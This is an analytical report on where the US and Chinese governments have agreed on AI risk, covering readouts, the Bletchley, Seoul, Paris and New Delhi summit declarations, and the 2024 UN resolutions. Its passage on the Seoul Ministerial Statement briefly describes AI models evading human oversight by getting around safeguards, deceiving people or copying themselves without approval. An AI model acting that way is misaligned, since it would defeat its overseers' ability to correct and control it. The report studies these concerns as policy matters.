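# Where the US and Chinese Governments Have Agreed on AI Risk

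## What counts as agreement between two governments

Since 2023, the US and Chinese governments have endorsed several of the same statements about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). These risks include autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside any government, and the use of AI in war. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named the first two as possible subjects for talks with Beijing, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But the two countries are also rivals in AI, and each has reasons to present a meeting with the other as a success. So knowing what they have agreed on means checking what kind of document records it, who issued it, and what each government did later.

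### The forms, from strongest to weakest

An agreement, in the broad sense, is a commitment about future behaviour to which each side consents. A treaty is the strongest form because it binds its members under international law. American lawyers use "treaty" only for a text that the Senate has approved. They call other binding texts executive agreements, which a president can conclude on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the Constitution. Both kinds bind, so the question is whether the governments intended to be legally bound. The Commerce Department's summary of the federal rules lists this intent among the criteria, along with the requirement that each party be a state, a state agency or an intergovernmental organisation.

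A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* warns that the United States regards some of its memoranda of understanding as binding. It advises negotiators who want a non-binding text to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and to use "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead.

No binding agreement between the United States and China on AI risk is publicly known. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* does not expect the current talks to produce a single arms-control treaty. Over one to two years, it expects technical channels between expert bodies, some political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures, which are small steps that make each side's behaviour easier for the other to predict.

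A joint statement is a single text that both governments approve and issue. It usually creates no legal duty, but each side has accepted every word. China, Russia and the United States issued one in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four numbered points, the last of which reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Each government published its own edition, however, and the wording differs. The title of the White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) puts the United States first, and its opening words call Xi Jinping "State Chairman" where the Chinese edition in English has "President". None of the four points mentions AI, although Xi raised the subject with President Donald Trump in Shenzhen that day. The US and Chinese governments appear never to have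 issued a joint statement of their own on AI risk.

A jointly endorsed declaration is a text that many governments accept in full, usually at a summit. Two governments can both endorse it without having agreed on anything directly with each other. The Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed at a British summit in November 2023, is an example.

Resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly are a still weaker form of agreement, at least when the Assembly adopts them by consensus. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that Assembly resolutions are recommendations without legal force, and that consensus means only that no state asked for a vote. Roughly 80 per cent of them pass this way. A state can let a text through while disliking parts of it. If it did not sponsor the text, it may give an explanation of position, a short speech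 that can set out how it reads the resolution, object to parts of it or simply welcome it. Co-sponsorship is stronger evidence of agreement than silence, since a co-sponsor formally puts its name to the draft. The Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024, one from an American draft and one from a Chinese draft.

Most of what Washington and Beijing have agreed on is on record only in readouts, which are each government's own account of a meeting. Matching readouts are good evidence that officials compared wording beforehand. Both governments' readouts included the November 2024 sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both later announced the 2026 AI dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying in September that the two countries had established a dialogue "to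 exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the same clause with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments also announced a channel for communicating about incidents.

"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for advanced AI. The administration's use of the term does not imply a system beyond human ability. The White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list uses only "AI". Even when two readouts closely match, one can include a claim that the other does not.

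Two governments can also use the same words to mean different things. In May 2026 both adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two readouts and finds that Washington meant a rivalry calm enough to do business in, while Beijing also meant respect for its "core interests", Taiwan above all. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

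A claim of agreement that only one side makes ranks lowest. After the same May summit, the White House reported agreement that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Arms Control Today, 2026).

The most important case on AI dates from November 2026, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has Xi calling on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is one president's proposal about AI in general,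 and the sentence does not mention armed forces. Bessent's account still carries some weight because he sat beside Trump at the meeting, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* records. But the United States had not yet published its own account of the talks when that report appeared. Eight days after Bessent spoke, the headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, presented the agreement as fact, though a longer version added that neither side had explained how it would work.

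An agreement between the two governments may leave no public text. Since 2022 American law has required the Secretary of State to send Congress both binding and significant non-binding instruments, but the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) identifies two gaps. The law exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It also requires officials to write down the substance of oral international agreements, but has no equally explicit rule for non-binding oral commitments. A spoken understanding between two presidents about military AI could fall into either gap. The lack of a document is therefore weak evidence that there was no agreement, but without one outsiders can't check what either president accepted.

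### Who speaks for each side

On the American side, the White House publishes the fact sheets and the president's remarks. The State Department conducts diplomacy, and its lawyers decide whether a text binds the country. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the public voice of the AI talks since May 2026, when he told CNBC that they would cover ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors, as Semafor reported. The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips.

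These officials do not always agree. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). One cabinet member's remark on television is weaker evidence of American policy than a White House document.

In China, the Foreign Ministry, under Wang Yi, speaks for the government abroad, and its spokespeople answer questions at regular briefings. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade, including China's objections to American chip controls. The State Council, the country's cabinet, issues national regulations and plans. Xinhua, the state news agency, publishes the official accounts of leaders' meetings. Global Times, a state-run newspaper with a sharper tone, is more useful for its reports from Xinhua than as a guide to policy.

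Xi has led China throughout the period since 2023, while in the United States Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces the Biden-era talks from the November 2023 decision to hold them to a meeting in Geneva six months later, and describes the results as modest. The two sides issued separate readouts of that meeting and no joint statement, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* points out. The Trump administration planned its first AI dialogue with Beijing for September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

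Liu describes the Biden approach as strategic competition with guardrails, and the approach that replaced it as managed rivalry through bilateral bargaining. Trump has since adopted the word "guardrails" as well. KJZZ reported that on 20 November 2026 he announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI.

### How each government describes the subject

US officials stress the country's lead, innovation and national security. Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers already use in cyberattacks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed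 dialogue with China but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported.

Beijing stresses development, sovereignty and a central role for the United Nations. When the Foreign Ministry confirmed the AI dialogue in May 2026, its spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of working together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September he called the dialogue an important pathway for AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should be at the centre of a fairer governance system. Wang Yi defines the "respect" that China asks of Washington as respect for sovereignty and for each country's chosen social system and development path. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says "fairness" rules out pursuing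 "unilateral absolute advantage", a position that is hard to reconcile with Trump's view of the American lead.

Within days of the September summit, Guo linked the dialogue to global governance, while Kratsios said it must not go in that direction. Neither statement cancels the agreement to talk, but together they make it less likely that the two governments want the same result from it.

### Five tests of depth

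The form of a document shows how formally two governments committed themselves, but not how much they agreed on or whether the agreement made any difference. Five further tests, illustrated here with an invented case, help to judge both.

Suppose two countries, Upland and Lowland, share a river, and Upland has a large dam on it. After their leaders meet, Upland's readout includes the line "the two sides will warn each other of dangerous releases of water". Lowland's includes "the two sides will cooperate on river safety".

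Two governments meet the *shared wording* test when both have published the same commitment. Upland's and Lowland's readouts share only a topic. Lowland's line would still be true if the two countries only held a conference on swimming lessons. If both readouts had included Upland's sentence, the leaders would have met this test, even though one government might take "dangerous" to mean a burst dam and the other a flooded field.

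A promise has *precision* if an outsider could tell whether it was kept. Upland's promise to warn of "dangerous releases" is too vague, but a promise to warn by telephone six hours before any release above 500 cubic metres a second would be precise. For many years, State Department rules applied a similar standard, excluding arrangements without "precision and specificity" from the international agreements that the department had to report to Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The AI incident channel has the same weakness as Upland's promise, because the White House did not define an incident when it announced the channel.

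*Obligation* is what each side owes. A treaty under which Upland "shall" telephone creates a legal duty, while a readout in which Upland "intends to" telephone creates an expectation. Ignoring that expectation can have real political consequences. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* notes that non-binding instruments may create moral and political incentives to comply, and that they sometimes serve as drafts for binding texts. But they are easy to abandon, since in American practice the president makes them on his own authority and a successor can drop them the same way.

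*Conduct afterwards* means what the governments went on to do. When the snow melts in spring and Upland opens the dam, the test is whether someone in Lowland gets a call. If the winter was dry and the dam stayed shut, the lack of a call proves nothing. If Upland's engineers had already been calling Lowland for twenty years before the leaders met, this year's call is no evidence that the agreement changed anything. The strongest evidence is a new practice that disadvantages the government adopting it, such as Upland holding water back for six hours while its own turbines stand idle.

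*Survival* means that the commitment outlasts a change of government or a quarrel over something else. Lowland might elect a president who campaigned against Upland, or the two countries might fall out over fishing rights. If the calls continue, both governments probably see an interest in them. If they stop, the agreement depended on the people who made it or on good relations between the two countries. NDTV reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem while the two of them were "in charge of things". The remark was friendly, but it was about the two men personally, and Trump has two years left in office.

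A commitment can do well on one test and badly on another, so it makes little sense to combine the results into a score. Two governments might sign a precise treaty and ignore it, or exchange warnings for decades on the basis of a vague readout. Wording, precision and obligation can be checked on the day a text is published, but conduct and survival take years to judge. There has been little chance to see whether commitments on AI survive a change of leadership, because since 2023 the presidency has changed only once in Washington and not at all in Beijing.

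## Declarations signed at international AI summits

The US and Chinese governments' shared record on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, begins with the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it on 1 November 2023, the first day of Britain's two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) singled out the United States and China among the endorsers in its press release.

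Britain invited China to the summit's ministers' meeting but not to a separate session for leaders, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea’s Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024) adds that the organisers aimed part of the summit at "like-minded countries", meaning democracies. The leaders discussed safety testing, so China endorsed the general declaration but took no part in the session on how to test models. At the summit, the United States also announced a national AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models.

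### The Bletchley text, clause by clause

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with the benefits the signatories expect from AI in health, education, science and climate policy. The signatories affirm that people should design and use AI in a safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" way. For AI already used in housing, employment and justice, they list matters that need attention, such as bias, privacy, transparency, human oversight and the protection of human rights. The declaration defines none of these terms, so the US and Chinese governments could both accept "human rights" without agreeing on what it means.

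The unusual part of the declaration concerns "frontier" AI. The definition covers general-purpose models, and some narrower systems that could cause harm, if they match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The declaration dates from November 2023, so almost every leading model released since then falls within the definition.

The signatories trace the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent," which roughly means that a system may do something other than what people wanted and that they may be unable to correct it. They add that both are hard to predict, partly because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

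The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration are "especially" concerned about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mention disinformation, as an existing problem that frontier systems may amplify. The wording is general, with no mention of weapons or pathogens in connection with biotechnology, or of attacks on hospitals or power grids in connection with cybersecurity.

The signatories then recognise a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", arising from the "most significant capabilities" of frontier models. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for diplomats to accept, and both governments accepted it. News reports sometimes overstated this passage. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI poses a potentially catastrophic risk "to humanity", a phrase the declaration does not use. The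 declaration also does not refer to human extinction.

The declaration gives developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, although companies were not parties to it. The signatories expect developers to meet this responsibility through testing, evaluations and other measures. They also encourage "all relevant actors" to be open about how they plan to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities. The testing clause leaves open who should run the tests, who should see the results and what should happen when a model fails. CSIS therefore goes too far in describing the declaration as a call for developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

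Governments kept a lot of freedom. Each may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and they expect their policies to differ. The signatories suit Washington by recognising the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and Beijing by welcoming policies that help developing countries build up their own AI capacity. "Where appropriate" or "as appropriate" appears five times, including in the central promise on frontier risks, which is to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". A government could therefore study the risks, take no action, and still claim to have kept that promise.

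The promises about science are somewhat firmer. The signatories resolve to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of frontier risks, to support an "internationally inclusive network" of safety research and to meet again in 2024. Britain also commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, its ministers told Parliament. Six months later, The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024) reported that the countries had not yet identified the risks in detail, because discussions were at an early stage and each nation had its own perspective.

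### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, the same month American and Chinese officials met in Geneva. The United States endorsed all three of the summit's texts and China endorsed none, according to the lists of signatories in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

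China had no opportunity to join the Seoul Declaration or its annexed Statement of Intent, which ten countries and the European Union adopted at an online session for leaders. The hosts did not invite China to the session, The Korea Times reported. In the declaration, the leaders call for international cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", a phrase absent from the Bletchley text. In the annex, they set out a plan for a network of safety institutes among "key partners".

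The third text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, is better evidence of what Beijing would and would not endorse. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted it on the second day. Chinese officials attended that session in person and took part in the discussion, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. However, China is not on the official list of signatories. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) likewise reported that China was present but "not part of the agreements". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives had signed the statement, which the official list contradicts.

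The ministers went well beyond Bletchley on severe risk, naming two kinds of capability that could pose it. A model might give meaningful help to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a risk would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. They also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions, and in promoting credible outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

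These commitments were still voluntary, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada criticised the Seoul results for lacking clear regulatory targets and specific criteria for assessing safety. The clause on national frameworks covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, which leaves out systems that a government keeps to itself. But governments that signed the ministerial statement accepted a description of particular dangers and a plan to measure them, neither of which the Bletchley Declaration had required.

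There is little evidence that the added detail kept China off the Seoul ministerial list. In its press release, the British government gave no reason for China's absence and said it looked forward to "continued engagement" with the country. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing from the list too. The day before, 16 companies, including at least one from China, had signed separate Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which leading developers were to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. A company's signature does not commit its government, but it shows that the subject was not off limits to Chinese firms.

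### Paris, February 2025

The positions reversed at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. China signed the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. The United States, three weeks into Trump's second term, refused to sign, as did Britain, which had hosted the first summit. China Daily (2025) reported that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed, while CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) reported 61 countries.

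The United States did not sign the Paris declaration, though both governments sent senior figures to the summit. Vice President JD Vance spoke, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the Chinese delegation as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

The Paris statement committed its signatories to little on safety. French officials had told CSIS in advance that safety would be one of five topics. Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025) reports two of the statement's six main priorities. One was a list of qualities that AI should have, among them openness, safety and trustworthiness, and the other was closer cooperation between countries to coordinate how they govern it. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that the 799-word statement dealt more with economic opportunity than with the safety measures of the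 earlier summits. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the discussion of risks had been a sideline. A note at the head of the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), restricts it to civil uses of AI "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

Severe risk is therefore unlikely to be why the United States refused to sign. The priority on international governance is a more plausible reason, since it resembles the "global governance" that Kratsios warned against in 2026, although he was speaking more than a year later, about talks with China. The state-run China Daily cited analysts who argued that the absence of the United States had made Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative more relevant.

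### New Delhi, February 2026

Both governments endorsed the same text again at India's AI Impact Summit, more than two years after Bletchley. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the declaration was released late on Saturday, 21 February, with both names on it. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that it had 88 endorsers that day and 91 three days later. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, so a shared endorsement is little evidence that two governments are close on other issues.

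The declaration has seven themes: access to AI resources, economic growth, security and trust, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. For most of them, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognise" a charter, platform or set of principles that others can use if they wish. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", or mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

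At Bletchley, the signatories affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to understand the potential risks of frontier AI and the actions to address them, but in New Delhi they noted only that a deeper understanding of AI's "potential security aspects remains important". The rest of the New Delhi passage on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation", which is close to the Trump administration's position. Beijing could welcome the declaration's opening promise to respect national sovereignty and its emphasis on wider access for all countries.

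### Do both governments sign only when the wording is broad?

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | "Catastrophic" harm, misuse, control, cybersecurity and biotechnology |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, May 2024 | Endorsed | Not invited to the session | Cooperation on safety science, with no particular dangers |
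| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not sign | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, plans for thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Safety as one element of a broad list, with the emphasis on economic opportunity |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Nothing on severe risk |

The Seoul Ministerial Statement best supports the idea that the two governments sign together only when the wording is broad. It is the most specific of these texts, and Chinese officials attended the meeting but did not sign the statement. Similarly, at summits on military AI, China endorsed a modest "call to action" in The Hague in 2023 but not a fuller blueprint the next year, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

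By most accounts, the Paris text was vaguer about danger than the Bletchley declaration, and the United States still refused to sign it. Broad wording on risk was evidently not enough when Washington disliked something else in the document or the project behind it.

The Bletchley Declaration is specific about the dangers of AI but vague about what its signatories had to do. It warns of catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. The New Delhi declaration, which the US and China also both endorsed, is vague about both the dangers and the duties. Both texts place only light duties on their signatories, and Bletchley is the only evidence that the two governments could describe severe dangers in the same words at a summit.

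Four summits are too few to establish a pattern, and the US administration changed after the second. The Biden administration endorsed every text it was offered, including the most specific, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Trump administration has refused one general text and accepted another, and the hosts of those two summits did not offer it anything as specific. The Seoul statement is the only direct test among the five texts of whether China would sign something detailed. China did not sign it, and its reasons are not on record.

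### Bletchley and the five tests

The Bletchley Declaration is better evidence of *shared wording* than any pair of readouts could be, because both governments endorsed one text. There are no rival versions to compare, and neither government can claim that the other accepted something it did not. It is less certain that they meant the same thing. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) refers to "a shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI", but Britain chaired the summit, and a host has every reason to describe its own summit that way. The signatories never explained what would count as a problem of "control" or how a government would recognise one.

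The Bletchley Declaration is imprecise and contains no threshold, deadline or reporting requirement. An outsider could check whether the signatories met again in 2024 as planned, which they did in Seoul. It is much harder to judge whether a government has cooperated enough to "identify" and "understand" the risks, or whether a developer's transparency has been "context-appropriate".

The declaration also creates no legal obligation. The signatories avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", as the State Department advises for non-binding texts, and instead "affirm", "welcome", "encourage" and "resolve". "Resolve" is the strongest of these, and they use it mostly for cooperation, dialogue and research. A government that ignored the declaration would risk only some embarrassment.

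The evidence on conduct after the declaration is mixed. The signatories had promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research, but the network that leaders agreed to build in Seoul included the United States, nine other countries and the European Union, and not China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported that Chinese research institutions launched their own body, the China AI Safety & Development Association, at the Paris summit. Geopolitechs interpreted it as China's response to the American and British safety institutes. Both countries thus gained organisations that work on the problems in the declaration, but these organisations developed separately. The declaration deserves little credit for the American institute, which Washington announced at the summit where the declaration was signed.

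The concerns behind the declarations seem to have lasted better than the texts. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the Trump administration refused to endorse the Paris statement and then endorsed one in New Delhi that does not mention catastrophic harm. However, the two subjects that Bessent proposed for talks with Beijing in September 2026 are more specific versions of loss of control and deliberate misuse, dangers that both governments had recognised at Bletchley almost three years earlier.

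## Resolutions adopted at the United Nations General Assembly

In 2024 the United States and China co-sponsored two resolutions on AI at the United Nations General Assembly, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. Co-sponsoring a resolution is stronger evidence of agreement than letting it pass. But both resolutions leave out military AI, treat AI mainly as a means of economic development, and barely mention the severe dangers that the two governments had recognised at Bletchley a few months earlier.

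### The American resolution, March 2024

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024) began as an American draft dated 11 March 2024. Fifty-five countries, not including China, sponsored the draft. The sponsors told reporters that they wanted a "shared approach" to AI, according to the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

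China joined the sponsors before the Assembly took up the draft on 21 March. The UN General Assembly's record of that day, *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), lists 71 countries as additional sponsors. Three were already on the draft, so the total came to 123. Russia was not a sponsor, but it did not ask for a vote, and the resolution passed without one. Fortune (2024) described it as the first UN resolution on AI.

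Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, told the Assembly that her diplomats had consulted more than 120 countries and that the draft built on initiatives including the Bletchley Declaration. She said that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes in election campaigns, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs, so she does not seem to have meant human extinction or a loss of control over AI.

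The resolution covers "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. It defines these as systems "in the non-military domain" that, among other qualities, are reliable, explainable and ethical, protect privacy, and respect human rights and international law. The definition also ties AI to sustainable development, which at the UN means the 2030 Agenda, a 2015 plan with 17 goals on matters such as poverty, health and climate. In the text, the Assembly first resolves to close digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries.

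In the firmest clause, the Assembly calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's enjoyment of their rights. China sponsored a text containing this clause. But the Assembly did not name any such systems or give anyone the power to decide which ones qualify, so neither government had to concede that any of its own systems did.

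A further paragraph sets out 17 measures to make AI safer and fairer. Several resemble the proposals of AI safety researchers:

- testing systems for risks before anyone deploys them
- letting users and outsiders report vulnerabilities, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents"
- labelling or watermarking AI-generated content
- human oversight of automated decisions that affect people
- sharing information about risks, including those of advanced systems

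The Assembly only encourages these measures, "where appropriate" and in line with each country's priorities. The clause on incidents is about members of the public alerting those responsible for a system, and has little to do with the government-to-government incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026.

### The Chinese resolution, July 2024

China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311, was adopted on 1 July 2024, within four months of the American one. When China submitted the draft, it had 28 sponsors, not including the United States. By the time the Assembly adopted it, it had more than 140, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, and Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States was one of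 them. Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were among the first sponsors of both the American and the Chinese drafts. Countries like these could support both texts because each promised them help.

Capacity-building means helping countries, usually poorer ones, get the infrastructure, skills and money they need to develop and use a technology. Most of the resolution's 15 paragraphs are about capacity-building. The Assembly encourages developed countries to share knowledge, train people, take part in joint laboratories and transfer technology. It also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the challenges that developing countries face.

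The Chinese resolution contains much less on safety than the American one. It has nothing on testing before deployment, incident reporting or watermarks, and the word "privacy" does not appear. It refers to human rights in the preamble and two numbered paragraphs, but omits the American resolution's call to stop using systems that violate them.

The Assembly adopted the Chinese text without a vote too. According to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, it adopted three other resolutions the same way that day, creating World Fair Play Day, World Kiswahili Language Day and World Conjoined Twins Day.

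### The risk clauses compared

| Subject | American resolution (78/265) | Chinese resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Non-military AI | Non-military AI |
| Source of risk | "Improper or malicious" design, development, deployment and use | The same words |
| Possible harms | Slower development, wider digital divides, bias and discrimination, less reliable information, violations of rights and privacy, accidents, "compound threats from malicious actors" | "Potential risks and challenges", with no examples |
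| Open-source AI | Encourages research on benefits and risks | Notes benefits and "potential risks" |
| Testing before deployment | Encouraged | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Encouraged | Absent |

The risk clause in the Chinese resolution begins with wording copied directly from the American one, covering AI systems that lack adequate safeguards and uses of AI that are inconsistent with international law. This counts as agreed wording, since both governments sponsored it twice. The American resolution then states that improper or malicious AI poses risks, and lists them. The Chinese resolution states only that it "could pose potential risks and challenges", which hedges the claim with both "could" and "potential", and lists no specific risks.

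Even the American list is milder than the Bletchley Declaration. Its closest reference to catastrophe is the "potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", which might cover a biological attack but could equally describe a wave of fraud. Neither resolution mentions biotechnology or the possibility that people might lose control of an AI system. The second resolution was about helping poorer countries use AI, so it was an unlikely place to raise these concerns. The Chinese government had accepted much stronger language at Bletchley eight months before it led that resolution, so the omission is no sign that it rejected them.

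Excluding military AI also removed what was probably the hardest subject. The two governments have often voted differently on other UN texts about autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Thomas-Greenfield said in March 2024 that she hoped the talks on the American draft would be a model for discussions of military AI. The Chinese resolution, adopted afterwards with American sponsorship, excludes the subject even more explicitly, with the words that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

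### How the two governments reached consensus

Diplomats negotiated both drafts in private, so the final wording is the best public evidence of what each side gave up. The clearest example is technology transfer, which developing countries have long asked for, while the United States restricts exports of advanced technology to China. Both resolutions call for it, but only "on mutually agreed terms". Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that the United States understood this "to mean a voluntary basis". On that reading, no government has to transfer technology, and the United States could sponsor both texts without changing its export controls.

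The word "voluntary" appears three times in the Chinese resolution, describing cooperative initiatives, joint laboratories and the frameworks for cooperation within the UN. These qualifications look like concessions made to win American support, although they may also have reassured other wealthy countries.

The wording on the UN's role is probably another compromise. Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. In the Chinese resolution, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, where it already had one. On AI, the Assembly says only that the UN system has "an important role to play" in capacity-building. The Biden administration could accept that without agreeing that the UN should make rules for AI companies.

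China kept some language that suited it. The Assembly notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI's development and global cooperation. That sentence and the call for a non-discriminatory business environment probably refer to American technology restrictions, which Beijing has long complained about. Washington could still sponsor the resolution because the clause on international law names no country, and the American government does not accept that its restrictions break international law.

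The shared text settled little between China and the United States. After the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, said China was "very appreciative" of the positive role the United States had played, ABC News reported. He then strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Bloomberg described the resolution as part of a "tug of war" between the two countries for AI supremacy and called it largely symbolic, which seems a fair description of its effect on American policy.

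Explanations of position normally help to show the reservations of countries that joined a consensus, but none were given for the American resolution. Mexico's delegate tried to give one, but the president of the Assembly refused her the floor because the meeting had moved on to another item. She insisted that she had asked in time. The lack of explanations therefore does not mean that the other 192 members had no reservations.

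The consensus therefore shows that neither government found the texts objectionable enough to oppose, and that each saw some advantage in supporting the other's. Joining also had little downside, since one text had 123 sponsors and the other more than 140. A government that stayed off either list risked looking indifferent to poorer countries, many of which had already signed on.

### The panel and the Global Dialogue

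In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. It passed without a vote while Joe Biden was still president. In the compact, governments committed to creating a UN scientific panel on AI and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. That went beyond the two earlier resolutions, which had created no new institutions.

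It took almost a year to settle the details. The Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. By then Donald Trump had been president for seven months. Resolution 79/325 provided for a panel of 40 experts and scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026.

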